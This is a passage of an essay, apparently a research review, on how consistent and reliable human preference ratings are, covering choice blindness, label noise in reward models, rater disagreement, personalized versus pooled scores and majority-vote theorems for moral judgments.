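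Keswani and colleagues then asked which of these changes a developer should respect. The steadier half of their participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers express their views better. Or they may have grown tired and looked only at the feature they cared about most, in which case their earlier answers do. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

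### Paintings, faces and AI replies

Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, had 76 people aged 3 to 99 rank pictures from least to most favourite, and rank them again two weeks later. There were four sets of eight pictures: painted landscapes, painted portraits, and photographs of the same kinds of subject. The researchers calculated how many places each picture had moved on average. The largest possible average is 4, which a complete reversal of the ranking would produce, and shuffling the pictures at random gives about 2.6. (Pugach and colleagues subtract the average from 4 and call the result stability.)

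Undergraduates were the most consistent, moving each picture 1.07 places on average. Elderly people moved them 1.69 places and children aged 3 to 6 moved them 2.06, which is still less than expected by chance. The age groups had only 9 to 16 members each, so the differences between them are uncertain. People were probably not just remembering their first ranking. In earlier studies that Pugach and colleagues cite, people with Alzheimer's disease ranked many kinds of pictures about as consistently as healthy people of the same age, although they remembered the pictures much less well.

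Pugach and colleagues cite Hönekopp's *Once more* (2006), in which university students rated the attractiveness of faces twice, a week apart. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.74. A correlation of 1 would mean that the second ratings followed the first perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

In an experiment from *Common Visual Preference for Curved Contours in Humans and Great Apes*, 27 people saw each pair of images twice and chose one image each time. They chose the same image again 76.5 per cent of the time when the images differed in content and 68.9 per cent of the time when they differed in contour.

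*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which participants read two AI replies to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT and said which they would prefer to receive. One of the replies used personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again and favoured the same reply in 68 per cent of cases. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one reply much better and 59 per cent when they had called it only slightly better. Participants could also answer that the replies were about the same, and switching to that answer counted as a change.

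### Why these figures cannot be compared directly

The 86 per cent figure for choices about kidneys is how often people gave their more common answer over many repetitions, while the 68 per cent figure for AI replies is how often two answers matched, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Someone who chooses patient A 86 per cent of the time will give matching answers on two randomly chosen occasions only about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

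A retest correlation is a different measure, but it can be converted if the ratings follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0.74 then means that two randomly chosen faces keep the same order about 77 per cent of the time. The similarity to the figure for kidneys means little, because such figures depend heavily on which options the researchers chose.

If a rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and each choice is independent of the last, the rater will give the same answer twice half the time when the two options have equal scores. The answers will match 61 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 1, 79 per cent when they differ by 2, and 91 per cent when they differ by 3. The same person, taking the same care, could therefore look erratic or very reliable depending on the pairs. Boerstler and colleagues chose some pairs because people disagreed about them, whereas Hönekopp's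 students rated whole sets of faces. None of these studies compared moral questions with equally close questions of taste.

The instructions differed too. In *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings*, the experimenters told people to go by their "automatic and spontaneous feelings" and not to feel any pressure to repeat an earlier choice. The kidney studies asked who should receive an organ. People who follow a passing feeling may well change their answers more often than people who are trying to be fair, even if their underlying views are equally firm. The second answer came anywhere from later in the same session to two weeks afterward.

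People are also inconsistent in choices that don't involve taste or ethics. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people repeated a choice between risky options when they were close to indifferent, and 70.8 per cent chose the same way. Reversal rates of up to a third are common in such research, according to the paper. The evidence suggests that people tend to repeat clear choices and waver over close ones, but it does not show whether moral views are more stable than tastes.

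### Swapped faces and reversed opinions

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice with the option they rejected. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) demonstrated this with a card trick. An experimenter showed a participant photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a photograph of the other woman behind the chosen one. The experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden photograph across the table, covering the chosen one with a sleeve. The participant picked up the face they had rejected and had to explain why they had chosen it.

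Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, including three with a swap. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, at the time. When Johansson and colleagues also counted people who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the total was no more than 26 per cent. People with unlimited time noticed more often, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

People explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Others described the face they had originally picked, for example by praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

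The effect also occurs with the taste of food. *Magic on the Menu* describes a version in which supermarket customers tasted two jams and said which they preferred. The jars had an opening at each end, and the experimenters turned them over before the customers tasted their choice again.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, adapted the trick to moral opinions. They gave 160 people in a park a two-page questionnaire and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. About half saw general principles, while the others saw issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale as a way to fight crime and terrorism.

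Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements that said the opposite. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to strongly agree that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and to explain their ratings.

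Hall and colleagues found that participants noticed about 41 per cent of the reversals immediately, or 47 per cent counting suspicions reported afterwards. Detection rates differed little between principles and current issues, except among politically active people, who noticed more reversals on current issues. Of all participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. People noticed more reversals when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals on statements they had rated 1 or 9.

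The detection rate was higher than for faces, but the procedures also differed, so this does not show that moral opinions are firmer. Participants in the park read each statement aloud, and the experimenter then repeated it and asked whether they agreed. Participants in the face study got no such prompt when they were holding the photograph.

Hall and colleagues asked whether an opinion can be real if the person who holds it will argue for the opposite minutes later. They were reluctant to say no, because that would mean many Swedes had no real views on the best-known moral issues of the day. They suggested that moral opinions may be more flexible than people suppose.

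A more cautious reading is that the trick tests only whether people notice a false record of their answer. Most people have good reason to trust a form they have just filled in. Someone who accepted a reversed statement might still have given their original rating on a fresh questionnaire the next day. The 13 per cent for faces therefore does not measure how often people would choose the same face twice. But the experiments do show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that an answer expressed the rater's view.

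An unnoticed swap can also change what people prefer. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that people in earlier studies came to like the substituted option more. A customer who comes to like the second jam better after a swap really does prefer it, but a swapped survey answer gives nobody a reason to think that government surveillance is right.

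### Swapped AI responses and flipped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on the kind of task that developers use to train reward models. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them on the next page the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. They raised no objection to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps.

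One participant had chosen a response about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The substituted response wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But not everyone who stayed silent had been fooled. In 69 of the 200 explanations, people described the response they had originally chosen. Nine participants did not object to any swap but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. AI models first sorted the explanations, so these categories are somewhat uncertain.

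Wu asked participants only which response was better, and a response can be better because it is more accurate, more useful, safer or more pleasant to read. The task therefore did not test taste or morality alone. A participant who praised the false statement about Lucifer, for example, made a factual error, regardless of their taste. Wu also made the swap after participants had chosen, whereas a developer would normally have recorded the original choice, so the 91 per cent figure does not mean that 91 per cent of ordinary training labels are wrong.

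In a separate experiment, Wu tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly reversing a fixed share of the labels on 160,800 comparisons from a public dataset, then training two kinds of reward model on the result. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were reversed for the smaller model, and about 33 per cent for the larger. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

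We would expect this from the arithmetic. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer poem A, and a fault reverses 30 per cent of the records at random. On average, about 59 records then favour A. The gap between the scores falls from 0.99 to about 0.37, but A still comes first. Accuracy depends only on which option scores higher, so it can stay nearly the same while the scores become much less informative. When half the records are reversed at random, no information remains. Wu found that a reward model trained on such records did no better than chance at picking the best of 64 responses, although the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as the number of responses grew.

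Wu also reversed only the 30 per cent of comparisons with the smallest gaps, and this did far more damage than reversing the 30 per cent with the largest. People also waver on close comparisons, but Wu reversed every comparison in the chosen group, whereas an undecided rater would answer some each way. If a rater is truly indifferent, inconsistent answers pull the estimated gap towards zero, which is the correct value. Errors that consistently favour one option are more harmful, because they can put the wrong option first.

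### Absent, constructed and genuine preferences

Human feedback may sometimes record no preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things that can lie behind an answer. A preference is absent if the rater has no view and answers only because the task requires it. It is constructed if the rater forms it on the spot from whatever considerations are prominent. It is genuine if it reflects the rater's real values or tastes, though it may still be weak or unsettled. An answer may also come from a fault in the process, such as a misread instruction.

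In the 1960s, Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers asked them the same political questions months apart. Psychologists later showed that the way a question is asked can create the preference it is supposed to measure. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate each one separately. They also respond differently to a 90 per cent survival rate and a 10 per cent death rate, although the two mean the same thing.

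Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistencies in PRISM, the dataset that includes the question about South Africa's president. They found 44 cases where one person's ratings of the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 of these to the person having no preference, 14 to preferences constructed while answering, 4 to faults in the process, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

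These proportions describe only answers that Ghafouri and colleagues had already identified as inconsistent, so they do not show that over half of all feedback is empty. The researchers classified these answers partly by judging whether the content could give anyone a reason to prefer one score to another. Someone who can't decide between 50 and 100 for a greeting might still choose consistently between a friendly greeting and a rude one.

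The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7 per cent of the pairs were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

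The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random noise that averages out. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show that the consistent raters were right about harm, since a rater who gave every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent and often wrong.

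A variable answer may still carry information. If a rater chooses A over B on 75 per cent of occasions, this looks like a weak preference for A, and the Bradley–Terry model represents it as a gap of about 1.1 between the two options' scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such answers can be defensible, but object that the same percentage can arise without any preference for A. A rater who always clicks on the left-hand option will also choose A 75 per cent of the time if A appears on the left in three comparisons out of four. Showing each option equally often on both sides would reduce that figure to 50 per cent. Similarly, a rater might choose A under three wordings of a question and B under a fourth, which researchers would discover only by deliberately varying the wording.

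A constructed preference can be good evidence of taste. Someone trying a soup for the first time has no stored opinion of it and forms one while eating. If they prefer it on three days out of four, a cook can sensibly serve it more often. Similarly, a rater who calls lie A worse than lie B in three sessions out of four shows a mild leaning, which a developer could use to fit that rater's values. But the other session, when the rater called B worse, may have been the only one in which they noticed the harm B had done.

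## What disagreement between raters means

Raters sometimes contradict their own earlier answers, for example when they are unsure which of two lies is worse. They also disagree with each other, even when each answers consistently. A developer who combines their choices has to decide whether to fit one score to everyone's choices or separate scores to different people's.

### A 60/40 split

Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose A nine times in ten, and the other 40 per cent choose B nine times in ten. Overall, A wins 58 per cent of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a score gap of about 0.32, the logarithm of 58/42. This looks like a mild preference for A, though every rater strongly prefers one or the other. Scoring the groups separately gives a gap of about 2.2 in favour of A for the larger group and 2.2 in favour of B for the smaller one.

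If A and B are two layouts for a recipe, a system that maximizes the pooled score gives everyone A, and 40 per cent of users get the layout they like less. Scoring the groups separately solves this problem, because each group gets the layout it prefers without making the other worse off.

Now suppose A and B are the two letters to the widow, and the question is which is right to send. A system with separate scores would recommend the comforting lie to the larger group and the honest letter to the smaller one. Each group would get the answer it already believed, so a mistaken group would not be corrected. A system with a pooled score would recommend the lie to everyone, because most of these raters think it is right. If the developer had recruited the two groups in the opposite proportions, the same system would have recommended the honest letter, even though the letters and the widow were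 the same.

In this example, separate scores predict a rater's next choice correctly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the pooled score. The figures are the same for the recipes and the letters. So a personalized model that predicts moral choices better has learned more about what each rater believes, but not necessarily more about what is right.

### One score or several

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues generally for separate scores, on the grounds that pooling serves an average user who may not exist and leads to responses that satisfy everyone only partly.

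Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated two raters, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. A model trained on their choices, without a record of who made which, learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater liked. Similarly, when one simulated rater favoured short sentences and the other long ones, the trained language model wrote far more medium-length sentences than either rater would have.

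A system trained on pooled comparisons can favour an option with lower average value, because comparisons record which option a person prefers but not how much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine that a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Short and long summaries have the higher average value, but medium ones win slightly more comparisons, so the system favours them. Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the average value from anonymous comparisons. Even a little information about the raters helps, such as knowing which pairs of answers came from the same person.

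These are good arguments about coffee and summaries. They also apply to personal values if the goal is to fit each person's values, since someone who puts honesty first may reasonably want an assistant that drafts honest letters. But they do not show that separate scores are a way to learn what is right. Shirali and colleagues concede that one policy for everybody may be better where a widely accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

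Some moral decisions require a single answer. If raters split 60/40 over which of two patients should get the only kidney, a hospital cannot follow both groups. It might follow the majority because voting is a fair way to settle a disagreement, but the fairness of a vote is not evidence that the majority picked the right patient.

When a user only wants advice, a system could describe both letters and explain why people disagree about them, rather than choose a side. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed to respect diverse views can lose this option if they select one target from several acceptable answers in the end. But presenting both sides is also a judgment about the question, and it would be a poor response to the rater who approved of the guards' cruelty.

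### How much taste people share

Whether personalization is worthwhile depends on how much people's tastes differ, which agreement between raters cannot show by itself. In the 60/40 example, two randomly chosen raters agree 51 per cent of the time. They would agree equally often if everyone were almost indifferent and chose A 58 per cent of the time. Only asking the same person twice distinguishes the two cases. Raters in the two camps repeat their answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for nearly indifferent raters.

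Hönekopp therefore used people's repeated ratings of faces to divide the variance (how spread out the ratings are) into parts. Shared taste appears as differences between the faces' average ratings. Private taste appears when a judge departs from those averages in the same way both times. Suppose Peter, Paul and Mary have average ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and Anne gives them 3, 4 and 7 both times. Her extra liking for Mary is private taste. If she had given Mary a 7 only once, it might have been a slip and would count as error.

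Hönekopp's beholder index is private taste divided by the sum of private and shared taste. In three experiments with a total of 162 judges, the index was between 44 and 56 per cent. Some judges also rated every face higher than other judges did. If this reflects how much they liked the faces, and not just how they used the scale, the index rises to between 57 and 65 per cent.

These percentages depend on the choice of faces. Hönekopp found a private share of 84 per cent using only faces with middling average ratings, and 35 per cent using only the most and least attractive faces. The absolute amount of private taste hardly changed, but judges had much less to agree about when the faces were all about equally attractive. A developer who compares good responses only with each other should also expect more of the remaining differences in judgment to come from personal taste.

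In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied the method to 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces. Ninety-five women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rated them all twice, a week apart. Among those who followed their own taste, the private share was 74 per cent for the artworks and 36 per cent for the faces. The rest had to judge what other people would like. Their average ratings correlated with the first group's at 0.98 for the faces, but only 0.64 for the artworks. So the women knew fairly well which faces others found attractive, but had a much vaguer idea of which abstract artworks others liked.

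*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found that people agreed more about faces and natural landscapes than about buildings and artworks. In a second experiment, the same people judged landscapes and the outsides of buildings. They agreed more about the landscapes but were equally consistent with themselves on both, so carelessness about the buildings does not explain the difference. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, gives the agreement figures from this research as 66 per cent for faces, 29 for landscapes, 12 for architecture and 8 for art. These figures measure agreement between observers, so subtracting them from 100 does not give a private share comparable to Hönekopp's.

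Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter in similar ways to most people's daily lives, while buildings and paintings do not. Low agreement means that we can infer little about one person's favourites from another's, not that the two people have opposite tastes. *Beautiful nature* (2018), the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' own account, therefore goes too far in saying that one person's favourite artwork is likely to be another's least favourite.

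### Ten designers and nine criteria

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professionals agree more than psychology students, using ten graphic designers with between 4 and 10 years of experience. Two panels of five designers each judged overall preference. One panel also judged mood and tone, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other judged separately whether an image had the colours, the arrangement and the text requested in its brief.

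Four AI models each produced an image for each of 80 briefs for items such as posters, logos and flyers. For each of the nine criteria, the designers compared the four images for every brief in all six pairs, without knowing which model had made which. The researchers then turned each designer's choices into a ranking.

Zhu and colleagues then ran three tests to check that the rankings differed from random ones. The first was Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two designers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Random rankings average 0. The designers' average ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for correct text, so two designers ordered a pair of images the same way 55 to 61 per cent of the time on average.

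The second test measured the size of the majority. If five people vote at random, the larger side gets 69 per cent of the votes on average, because it always has at least three of the five. (Zhu and colleagues list 62.5 per cent, but the probabilities they give for random votes produce an average of 68.75.) The designers' majorities averaged 72 to 77 per cent, depending on the criterion. They were unanimous on 17 per cent of pairs, against 6 per cent expected by chance. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance on any of the nine criteria, but the agreement was modest.

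To compare the designers' agreement with agreement on other kinds of taste, the researchers drew groups of five people and four items from larger datasets. Two people ordered a pair of sushi types the same way about 57 per cent of the time, and a pair of films 61 per cent. The designers' average of 58 per cent was in the same range. People judging general AI-generated images agreed more, at 65 per cent.

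The third test looked for cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random rankings produce a cycle for 21 per cent of briefs. The designers produced one for 6 to 15 per cent, and the rate was clearly below chance on four of the nine criteria. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers shared a weak common taste and did not form factions with different tastes.

The cycle test cannot support this conclusion, because it would miss a 60/40 split. Suppose three designers share one ranking and the other two share a different one. The three win every vote, so the majorities follow their ranking and never form a cycle. A developer relying on this test might decide that one score was enough and overlook two in five people.

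In each panel, one designer disagreed with the others more than anyone else did. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving such designers' answers a different weight or collecting a second round of judgments. A second round would be more informative, because each designer judged each set of images only once. If such a designer gave the same answers again, they would have an unusual taste that a separate score could fit. If their answers changed, they may have been guessing.

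The designers agreed most about whether the text was correct, which a developer can check against the brief. On the purely visual criteria, they agreed about as little as people do when choosing sushi. This low agreement is weak evidence against Hume's hope that practised judges would converge, since the four images may often have been about equally good.

The designers' taste was also hard to predict from other people's. HPSv2.1, a reward model trained on more than 640,000 comparisons of AI-generated images, matched the designers' majority choice only 54 per cent of the time. A small model trained on the designers' own choices matched it 61 per cent of the time, and individual designers matched it 74 per cent of the time on average.

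### Why raters of AI responses disagree

The designers knew which quality they were judging, but raters of chatbot responses often have to say only which one is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets of such comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which together contain more than 20,000 pairs of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw at most a slight difference. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories.

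| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% | Whether to describe a database server or act as one when asked to "pretend" |
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Different layouts for a comparison of two hot pots |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of *Jabberwocky* |
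| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Simpler or more technical accounts of Schrödinger's cat |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Whether to attempt an oddly written sum |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Different objections to a loaded question about Latinos |
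| Error | 14% | 24% | A wrong method for a problem in number theory |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes.

These causes of disagreement need different remedies. Some users want 53 words about necklaces and others want 356, so separate scores suit them. Raters who understood the database request differently may have the same taste, so the system should ask what the user meant. If some raters missed a false statement in a response, the developer should correct the error rather than preserve it in a separate score. The question about disciplining a pet is partly moral, and a developer may want one policy on it for everyone. A single dataset contains all of these disagreements, and the recorded votes don't show which cause produced each one.

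Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than their errors. The figures only partly support this. The three people who sorted the samples saw how the responses differed, but did not ask the raters for their reasons. A rater may have preferred the shorter answer because they like brevity, or because they did not finish the longer one. The sorters also agreed only moderately with each other.

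A reward model's scores do not show which pairs are disputed either. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on both datasets and checked whether small gaps between scores identified the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. The gaps did slightly worse than guessing, even when the training data included every rater's individual vote. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response did better. Given one disputed and one undisputed pair, they would identify the disputed one about 58 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A developer can use such a model to predict disagreement, but not to tell whether it will be about taste, facts or ethics.

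### How an analyst could tell the causes apart

An analyst could start by looking at the individual answers as well as their average. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, picked out photographs with similar average beauty ratings but very different patterns of ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, a photograph of a bull terrier averaged 3.5 and one of a bookshop averaged 3.8, but the dog's ratings clustered at the low and high ends while the bookshop's clustered in the middle.

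Repeating some questions would separate steady differences between raters from guesswork, as in Hönekopp's experiments, but it would not clearly identify bad raters to remove. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's inconsistency about harmful prompts with the inconsistency that random answers would produce. Most people were more consistent than random, but they ranged gradually from consistent to inconsistent, with no separate group of careless raters.

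Raters may also disagree only in how they use the labels. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes raters who differ in how readily they attach several emotions to the same text. Zhu and colleagues asked their designers to flag invented elements in the images, and the share that each designer called "major" ranged from 3 to 26 per cent. An "unclear" option helps separate doubt from disagreement. In one emotion dataset, raters chose it in 3,411 of 211,225 answers.

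An analyst can look for misreadings by asking raters to mark the words behind their answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that some raters called hateful and others merely offensive. The words raters highlighted overlapped about as much when they chose different labels (0.59 on average) as when they chose the same label (0.57). So raters who disagreed had probably not overlooked different parts of the post, though two people can highlight the same joke when only one understands it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) uses mouse tracking to record which passages raters read, skip and reread. This could show that a rater never reached a paragraph containing a false statement.

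Raters can also explain their own disagreements. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, the raters looked at each other's answers and sorted the differences into errors, different interpretations, and answers that were both correct. They had given identical answers for 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72 per cent of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from interpretations that the raters accepted as valid.

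Varying the details of a moral case can show differences in how people reach their answers that a simple vote would hide. In an experiment from *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, participants judged the same action in six versions of a case that differed in one number. Of the participants, 55 per cent always found the action acceptable, 18 per cent never did, and 27 per cent changed their answer with the number, mostly at the point where harm would follow if everyone who wanted to take the action did.

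An analyst could also supply a missing fact, for example that nobody lost a job because of a lie, and ask again. Suppose the raters still split 60/40 after all these checks. If they were choosing which recipe layout they like, the analyst now knows what each rater likes and can fit separate scores. If they were judging which letter is right, the analyst has two informed and sincere groups but still does not know which group is right, if either is.

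### Why agreement does not establish moral truth

Suppose instead that 95 per cent of raters chose the comforting letter. The gap between the scores would be 2.9, and a second sample of raters would very probably favour the same letter, so the result would be reliable. But an average can be reliable even when raters barely agree. Hönekopp calculates that if 80 judges' ratings correlate with each other at only 0.10, the reliability of their average is still 0.90, which means that another 80 judges would produce nearly the same averages. A reliable average therefore does not show that people agree or that they are right.

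Raters can genuinely agree for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. Chamberlain describes a study in which both adults and four-year-olds paid attention to symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them. The adults may have come to like symmetry by seeing so much of it. That would not make their preference mistaken, and a designer could still use symmetry to please them. But if raters all condemn an act because they grew up with the same prejudice or read the same false report, we have reason to doubt their verdict.

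Raters can agree closely without judging the right thing. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, different people's ratings of gender correlated at 0.79, close to the 0.87 between each person's own two ratings. For dominance, the correlations were only 0.37 between people and 0.62 between each person's own ratings. Even if everyone had agreed about which faces looked dominant, this would not show that the people photographed dominate others. Raters may likewise agree about which of two acts sounds worse without knowing which did more harm.

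Agreement between raters is better evidence if they reached their answers separately and have some ability to recognise the truth. Identifying the truth by majority vote requires the same conditions. Even if cultural relativists are right, a developer would still have to show that the raters represent the relevant culture.

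## Which errors a learning system can correct

Suppose lie A only embarrassed somebody, while lie B cost an old man his savings and is therefore worse. Four raters still call A the worse lie. Ann meant to pick B and clicked the wrong button. Ben read a summary that left out the savings. Carla read a full account, but it described lie A's victim crying, and vivid details always sway her. Dev read the same account carefully and sees nothing wrong with cheating old people.

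Ann made a random slip, Ben lacked information, Carla made a systematic error, and Dev has mistaken values. (Calling Dev mistaken assumes that his own opinion does not settle the matter, which only a subjectivist would dispute.)

The developer receives the same record from all four. Collecting more answers helps with slips like Ann's, because other raters will slip the other way. Ben would probably change his answer if someone showed him the full account. A plainer description might be enough for Carla, if someone has noticed what sways her. Dev already has the facts and has thought about them, so it would take an argument to change his mind, and he might reject it.

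These errors can overlap. If every rater reads Ben's summary, his missing information becomes a systematic error.

### When a majority of 101 is right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote can correct individual errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern version. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each person independently has the same chance, above one half, of choosing the correct one. Then the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows, approaching 100 per cent.

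If 101 raters are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, because on average about 61 raters are right and the number seldom falls as low as 50. If each rater is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. In both cases a developer would typically see a split of about 61 to 40, which the Bradley–Terry model would turn into a score gap of about 0.4. The developer could not tell from the votes alone whether the majority was right.

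Independence is also hard to achieve. Raters who never speak to each other may still rely on the same summaries. Suppose the summaries are fair in 80 per cent of cases, where each rater is right 70 per cent of the time, and misleading in the rest, where each rater is right 20 per cent of the time. Each rater is then right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority of 101 will be right in almost every fair case and wrong in almost every misleading one, so it will be right about 80 per cent of the time, and adding a thousand raters would not improve this. If the raters' errors were independent, a majority of 101 would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

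An analyst could restore independence by considering the fair and misleading cases separately. But raters are usually wrong in the misleading cases, so the theorem's other condition, competence, fails there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and concludes that even a huge group can be wrong.

The theorem does not apply when 101 people say which soup they like, because there is no single correct answer. It does suggest why asking one person repeatedly works well for taste. Someone who has tried both soups will usually name the one they prefer, so their occasional mistakes tend to cancel out. There is no similar guarantee that people are right more often than not about a difficult moral question.

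### Value plus bias

Suppose a rater's choice depends on how bad they would think each lie without any bias, u, plus whatever the bias adds, b. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) + b(A) − u(B) − b(B)]))

Suppose a second rater has no bias, and their value for each lie is the first rater's u + b. Every sum in the formula is the same for both raters, so they have the same chance of making each choice. If the fitted gap is 0.99, the difference in value could be 0.99 with no bias. It could also be −0.50 with a bias of 1.49, and without that bias the rater would call B worse. Both explanations would fit the data equally well, even with unlimited comparisons.

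Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show how easily developers can miss this. They studied language models that compare answers in place of human raters. Such judges often favour elaborate answers, and the obvious remedy is to estimate a term for elaboration in the Bradley–Terry model and subtract it. But in 48 sets of real judgments, every possible value of that term fitted the data exactly equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

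The software still returns an estimate because it assumes that elaborate answers are no better or worse than plain ones. In a test designed to make this true, each set contained 30 answers, five of them fully correct. The correction raised the share of those five that a small Llama model's judgments placed at the top from 50 to 82 per cent. On two public benchmarks, SummEval and Nectar, it made the results worse. When longer answers are better, the correction removes some of the credit they deserve along with the bias.

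Xu and colleagues also found ways to get the missing information. Developers can easily estimate a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first by showing the same two answers in both orders. They can measure the effect of elaboration by writing the same content in a plain and an elaborate form and assuming both are equally good. They can also check a proposed correction against ten or more answers whose quality they already know.

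For moral comparisons, these methods need moral assumptions. A developer could measure the effect of the victim's tears by describing lie A with and without them and seeing whether Carla changes her answer, but tears can also be evidence of harm. The developer could also change the victim's nationality. Many people would call any resulting difference a bias, while a rater who thinks we owe more to our compatriots would call it part of their values. The experiment can measure this effect precisely, but assigning it to u or b requires a moral judgment.

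Comparing raters with each other helps only with biases they don't share. *BA-DPO*, a 2026 paper on adjusting for annotators' biases, proves that a single learned score can absorb a bias common to all raters but not individual raters' departures from it, because the score depends only on the prompt and the response. A personalized score also depends on the rater, so it could absorb those departures too.

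### Explaining everything a person does

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, which includes the person's biases and turns the goal into actions. They prove that even an observer who knew what someone would do in every situation could not work out their goal, because for any goal there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour. For example, a friend who always comforts a widow may be kind and good at comforting her, or cruel and so inept that every attempt to hurt her comforts her instead.

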